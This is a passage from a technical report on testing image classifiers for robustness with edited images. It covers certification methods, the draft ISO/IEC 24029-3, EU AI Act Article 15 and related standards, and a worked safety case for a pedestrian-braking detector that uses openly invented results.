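A program can find all the exact points where the answer changes. In one example, CLIP's answer stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa".

Yang and colleagues compared the results with paths fitted to real photographs, measuring the share of each path on which the prediction stayed the same. The two shares differed by an average of 11.3 percentage points for car colours and 26.8 for aircraft viewpoints. The calculation is exact for a change in CLIP's numbers, but that change may not match the change in a photograph. The method can allow for a mismatch of a given size, but the team didn't measure the size of the actual mismatch.

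*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies robustness to a different kind of change. It studies models that first predict named concepts from an image and then use them to choose a label, and it measures how many concepts can flip before the label changes. A developer would still need to find out how many concepts a real change in the scene would flip.

A proof over a generator's codes has a similar gap because it doesn't cover real scenes that the generator can't draw. If the generator draws fog only in daylight, a proof for every density of its fog doesn't cover fog at night. The proof also doesn't establish that y is the correct label throughout the region. If some codes in the region turn a van into a lorry, the proof certifies that the classifier will label that lorry a van.

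To estimate what share of real foggy photographs the proof covers, a tester could take a random sample of them and search the certified region for a code that reproduces each one. The tester would then check that the classifier gives the photograph and its reproduction the same, correct answer. Because this tests only a sample, the failure rate could still be 0.1% even if 3,000 photographs produced no failures.

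## Safety standards and the evidence an edit test must supply

A 0.1% failure rate would be excellent in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be far too high in a car that has to stop for pedestrians. Current laws and technical standards on AI mostly leave developers to set the acceptable rate, and they give little guidance on testing with edited images.

### What current documents require

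The closest thing to a standard for edit tests is part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods, part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal proofs, and part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical tests. ISO circulated a draft of part 3 in December 2025, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to its ISO stage listing.

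The draft includes "a certain semantic change of an image" among the changes a system may need to withstand. Testers may transform existing images or generate new ones. When they compare an image before and after a change, the two should form a "minimal pair" that differs only in the attribute under test. Testers must document their tools, test each change separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations of changes.

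Developers have to set and justify a limit on the failure rate before the test, but ISO suggests no numbers. A system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the limit. This rule ignores sampling error. With a 5% limit and 100 test images, a system with a true failure rate of 8% would still pass about 9% of the time, by failing on four images or fewer. If the tester instead required the upper end of a 95% confidence interval to be below 5%, the same system would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

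The draft also has no procedure for checking that an edit changed only what was intended, although a minimal pair depends on this. It does not require a null edit either.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finck (2025) interprets this as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds legal shortcomings in the provisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds.

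The Commission's summary places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A classifier that fails on green cars therefore seems to have a robustness problem, while sticking a misleading note on an object to fool the classifier is closer to an attack. The same edit test could supply evidence on both robustness and cybersecurity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

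Article 15 will not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. The EU regulates AI in cars and aircraft mainly through its vehicle and aviation laws, and the 2026 amendment extended this approach to machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

Developers of other high-risk systems will be able to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which the Commission formally recognises as meeting the law's requirements. The robustness standard is at an early stage. The Spanish regulator AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for accuracy and robustness, but a July 2026 list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), gives that number to a document on transparency. The German standards body DIN has since opened a separate project for robustness, part 5 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*, with a start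 date of 4 August 2026, only 16 months before the first duties apply.

A European draft on computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18281, is further along, and CEN lists its publication for March 2027. In it, the standards bodies define metrics such as accuracy and the overlap between regions, and recommend test images that are statistically representative of real operating conditions. They also warn that good scores alone do not guarantee stable performance in every setting, and refer to prEN 18229-2 for robustness.

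ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works properly but the software doesn't recognise the person in front of it. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers AI in vehicles more broadly. Under EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation, applicants are expected to define the operational design domain and show that a trained model is stable and robust.

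The US Food and Drug Administration also issues recommendations for AI medical devices. One useful idea is the change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make to a model and how it will test them.

A new automotive project aims to be more specific. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), by the Chinese broadcaster CRI, reports that experts from China and the United States will jointly lead work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said current standards for automated driving need measurable indicators, and gave a maximum of one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

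This is a proposal for a standard that experts have yet to write, and the report doesn't define what counts as a failure. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, the limit would allow 30,000 failures a year. That might be acceptable if most were harmless or another safeguard caught them, but not if each one meant failing to brake for a pedestrian.

| Document | Status | Legal force | Limit on failures |
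|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, neural networks | Draft, December 2025 | Voluntary | Developer sets it before the test |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding | "Appropriate level" |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Draft, March 2026 | Voluntary | Depends on the use |
| EN 18229-5, robustness | Project, August 2026 | Voluntary once published | Not yet known |
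| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published in 2022 and 2024 | Voluntary | Depends on the hazard |
| Chinese-led automotive standard | Project, September 2026 | Voluntary once published | One failure per 10,000 hours proposed |

### A safety argument for a pedestrian detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build one for a machine-learning component. The developers define what the component must do in the wider system, then collect evidence about its requirements, training data, training process, test results and deployment.

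*SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022) presents a complete safety case, developed using AMLAS, for a pedestrian emergency braking system. The system, also called SMIRK, combines a radar, a camera, the YOLOv5 object detector and an anomaly detector that flags unusual inputs. It runs in a simulator, and its safety case covers a restricted operational design domain.

The case also rests on Socha and colleagues' assumption that the development process meets ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. They provide no safety assurance for external tools, including testing tools, which is reasonable for a research demonstrator. In an edit test, however, the editor and validator are external tools that produce the evidence, so the developer has to show that they work.

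The example below shows how a developer might make the argument for a similar system, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians on rural roads at up to 60 km/h. All the test results are invented.

The main hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Braking hard for no reason is also dangerous, because the car behind may hit it. To test for both, a tester can add snow to a scene with a pedestrian and check for a missed detection, or add it to an empty road and check for a false one. The example covers only missed detections.

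The developer next defines the operational design domain, which here is daylight driving on dry, wet or snow-covered roads. The definition should include how common each condition is.

The required behaviour has to follow from the hazard. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague, because a detection is useful only if the car still has room to stop. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* notes that the relationship between a system's safety requirements and those of its machine-learning component is not always obvious. In this case, simple physics provides the link. The distance a car needs to stop is

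d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, the results are:

| Road | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 28 m |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 36 m |
| Snow | 2.5 m/s² | 64 m |

An edit that adds snow preserves the label "pedestrian", but the detector must now recognise the person from farther away. A detector that first recognises the person at 40 metres does so early enough on a dry or wet road, but too late on snow. A tester who edits only pictures of pedestrians 30 metres away could report a perfect score and miss this problem.

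The developer also has to decide how often the detector may fail. Converting an hourly limit into a miss rate for an image test requires an estimate of how often the car meets the hazard. Suppose the whole car is allowed one failure per 10,000 hours, as in the Chinese-led project, and the developer assigns a tenth of that to missed pedestrians. The detector may then miss one pedestrian in 100,000 hours. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours, this allows one miss in 1,000 encounters, or 0.1%. In a city where it has to brake once an hour, the limit is one miss in 100,000 encounters.

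The next step is to list the attributes that should not affect detection. ISO's draft describes two ways to do this. Developers can break the operational design domain down into weather, lighting and road conditions, or work backwards from failures in the field. A good list needs both methods. In the rover tests by Mozumder and colleagues, dust storms caused failures, although the available Mars images showed no dust storms. For the car, the list might include clothing colour, background, snow, pose and carried objects. It might also include crosswalks, because a search has already linked them to another detector's confidence.

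The tester then edits recordings of real encounters. Short video clips are better than single images, because the car sees a pedestrian in many frames. Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds the person in at least three of five frames, and the detector misses the person in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in 0.9% of encounters. But if a green coat causes the misses, the detector may miss the person in every frame. If every miss lasts all five frames, the car fails to brake in 10% of encounters. The editor also has to keep the coat the same shade throughout each clip, or some frames may be easier for the detector than they would be on a real road.

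Before counting failures, people have to check that the edited clips still show a visible pedestrian at the same distance. Just five invalid clips among 5,000 could reach the 0.1% limit if they were counted as failures.

Suppose the developer tests 5,000 independent encounters for each attribute, and people confirm that every miss is a real error. The developer applies the 0.1% limit to each attribute separately, so that good results in common conditions can't offset failures in rare ones.

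| Edit | Missed pedestrians | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colour | 1 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Background | 3 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Snow | 40 | 0.80% | 1.04% |

All the evidence for clothing colour supports the claim. The background result is inconclusive because the measured rate is below 0.1% but the upper limit is above 0.1%. The result would pass under the rule in ISO's draft. A larger test could settle the question.

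The detector clearly fails on snow. The developer could retrain it and test it on new clips, limit the car to 40 km/h on snow, or exclude snow from the operational design domain. The speed limit would cut the stopping distance from 64 to 30 metres and make the detector's task much easier. Limiting the speed and excluding snow both add a new claim to the safety argument, that the car recognises snow reliably, and this claim needs its own evidence.

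The last step is to work out how a missed detection affects the whole car. If either the radar or the camera can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss the pedestrian. With a miss rate of 1% each, that would happen in one encounter in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but in up to one in 100 if the same conditions made both miss. If the camera has to confirm the radar's detection, the car fails to brake whenever the camera misses the pedestrian. The same image test result can therefore imply very different risks, depending on how the car combines its sensors and whether they tend to fail together.

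### What a test standard would have to specify

Another developer could follow the same steps and get a much better result by choosing easier edits, a more lenient validator or a different limit. A standard would have to restrict these choices.

| Part of the test | What the standard would specify |
|---|---|
| Attributes | A list based on the operational design domain and known failures, with a range and a required behaviour for each |
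| Tools | The exact editor and validator, their settings, and a stored copy of every image, including rejected ones |
| Validation | Maximum rates of false accepts and failed edits for each attribute, checked by people |
| Null edits | A control for each type of edit, and the highest failure rate it may cause |
| Sampling | Random selection of seeds and edits, and a method for analysing repeated edits of one seed |
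| Acceptance | A limit set before the test and compared with the upper end of a confidence interval |
| Real images | A minimum sample for each attribute, and a rule for when the results disagree |
| Held-back tests | Seeds and edits that the developer has not seen |
| Retesting | The changes to a system that require a new test |

The null edit determines how strict a limit the test can support. Suppose repainting a coat in its original colour makes the detector miss 0.3% of pedestrians. A test with that editor can't show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, even if changing the colour adds no errors. Subtracting 0.3% from the result would be risky, because the null edit and the real edit may cause errors on different images. The tester needs a better editor or a different kind of evidence.

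Testing on real images can reveal that edited images are too easy for the detector. Suppose it misses 0.8% of pedestrians in edited snow but 9 of 300 (3%) in real snow. The real sample is small, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.8% would miss nine or more pedestrians in only about one in 1,000 such samples. The real scenes may be harder for reasons other than snow, such as distance or dirt on the camera. For a safety argument, the developer should still use the 3% rate until someone explains the difference.

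A small sample of real images is mainly useful for checking the editor. It can't replace the edited sample, because even 300 encounters without a miss aren't enough to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

A developer can also pass by making enough attempts. If a detector that is just at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten retrained versions that are no better has about a 40% chance of at least one pass. Using new images for each attempt prevents the developer from training on the test but doesn't remove the advantage of repeated attempts. The standard would need to limit the number of attempts or make the passing criterion stricter for each one, and require developers to report them all. For ten attempts, allowing a 0.5% chance of a false pass on each would keep the chance of at least one false pass below 5%.

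The rules for retesting should cover more than retraining. Moving a network to a different chip can change its numerical precision, and ISO's draft recommends checking that the system is still within its limits afterward. Developers must also regularly collect data from real use and test the system against the original limits. The standard could borrow the change control plan used for medical devices, so that a developer and an assessor agree in advance which updates need a full test and which need only a partial one.

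Updating the editor can change the detector's failure rate even if the detector stays the same. For example, more realistic snow may cause more failures. Testing the same detector on edits from both editor versions, using the same seeds, would show how much of the change comes from the editor.

### Whether a common standard would help

The main benefit would be making suppliers' results comparable. If one supplier reported a 1% failure rate for light snow and another reported 3% for a blizzard, a car maker could not tell which detector was better. When a classifier's rank depends on the strength of the edit, as it did in CNS-Bench, a supplier that chooses the strength can pick one that favours its own classifier. Tamponi and colleagues warn more generally that vague robustness requirements leave providers with too much to interpret and make arbitrary choices more likely.

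Critics can reply that developers will train on any fixed set of test images. Training on edited snow may make a detector better in real snow. But if the detector learns how one editor renders snow, or memorises the scenes in the test, its score would improve much more than its performance on the road.

A standard can reduce this risk by specifying how to make the test images rather than the images themselves. An independent laboratory could draw new seed images for each test and use a second editor that the developer doesn't know about. Developers would still have a public set for practice. If a detector missed 0.1% of pedestrians in the public set and 2% in an equally difficult private one, the laboratory would have good evidence of overfitting. The seed images also have to come from new scenes. ISO's draft recommends test data that is semantically independent of the training data, and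 an edited copy of a training image would not be independent in that sense.

Secret tests make it harder for developers to check the laboratory's work, and developers learn much less from a failure if they never see the image. The laboratory could release the images after each test and make new ones for the next, but that would take more editing and checking. There are also only a few leading image editors, so a developer could train on pictures from all of them. This makes the real-image check more important.

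The objection that synthetic images may not represent real use is harder to answer. Real photographs are a good check for common conditions such as rain, but they are scarce for the conditions where editing is most useful, such as a child running across a snowy road. In those cases, a failure on a valid edited image is a good reason to investigate, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. A standard could count failures on valid edited images against a system in any condition, but count passes in its favour only where tests on real images have confirmed that edited images give similar results. Under such a strict rule, developers might have to exclude some rare conditions from the operational design domain or add another safeguard.

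Others may object that no single limit suits every hazard. A Mars rover that misses a large rock could end its mission, but it moves slowly and can wait for a dust storm to pass. A car at 60 km/h has a second or two to react. Which type of error is more serious also varies. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, which should miss some safe videos if that keeps harmful ones out. In a shop, by contrast, staff may accept false alarms if the system detects most shoplifters.

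These differences are a good reason not to put one failure rate in a general standard, but the standard could still include a common method for deriving the rate, calculating the confidence interval and auditing the edits. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, and separate standards that identify each field's risks and suitable tests. A standard for cars could then set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, and one for rovers could set a maximum rate of missed rocks. If the developer alone chose the limit, a weak system could pass because the limit was generous.

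Tamponi and colleagues also suggest a repository of tests and benchmarks that experts can update as methods change. This would suit edit tests, because companies release new image editors much faster than standards bodies revise their documents. The standard could set the maximum error rates for an editor and validator, and the repository could list the versions that currently meet them.
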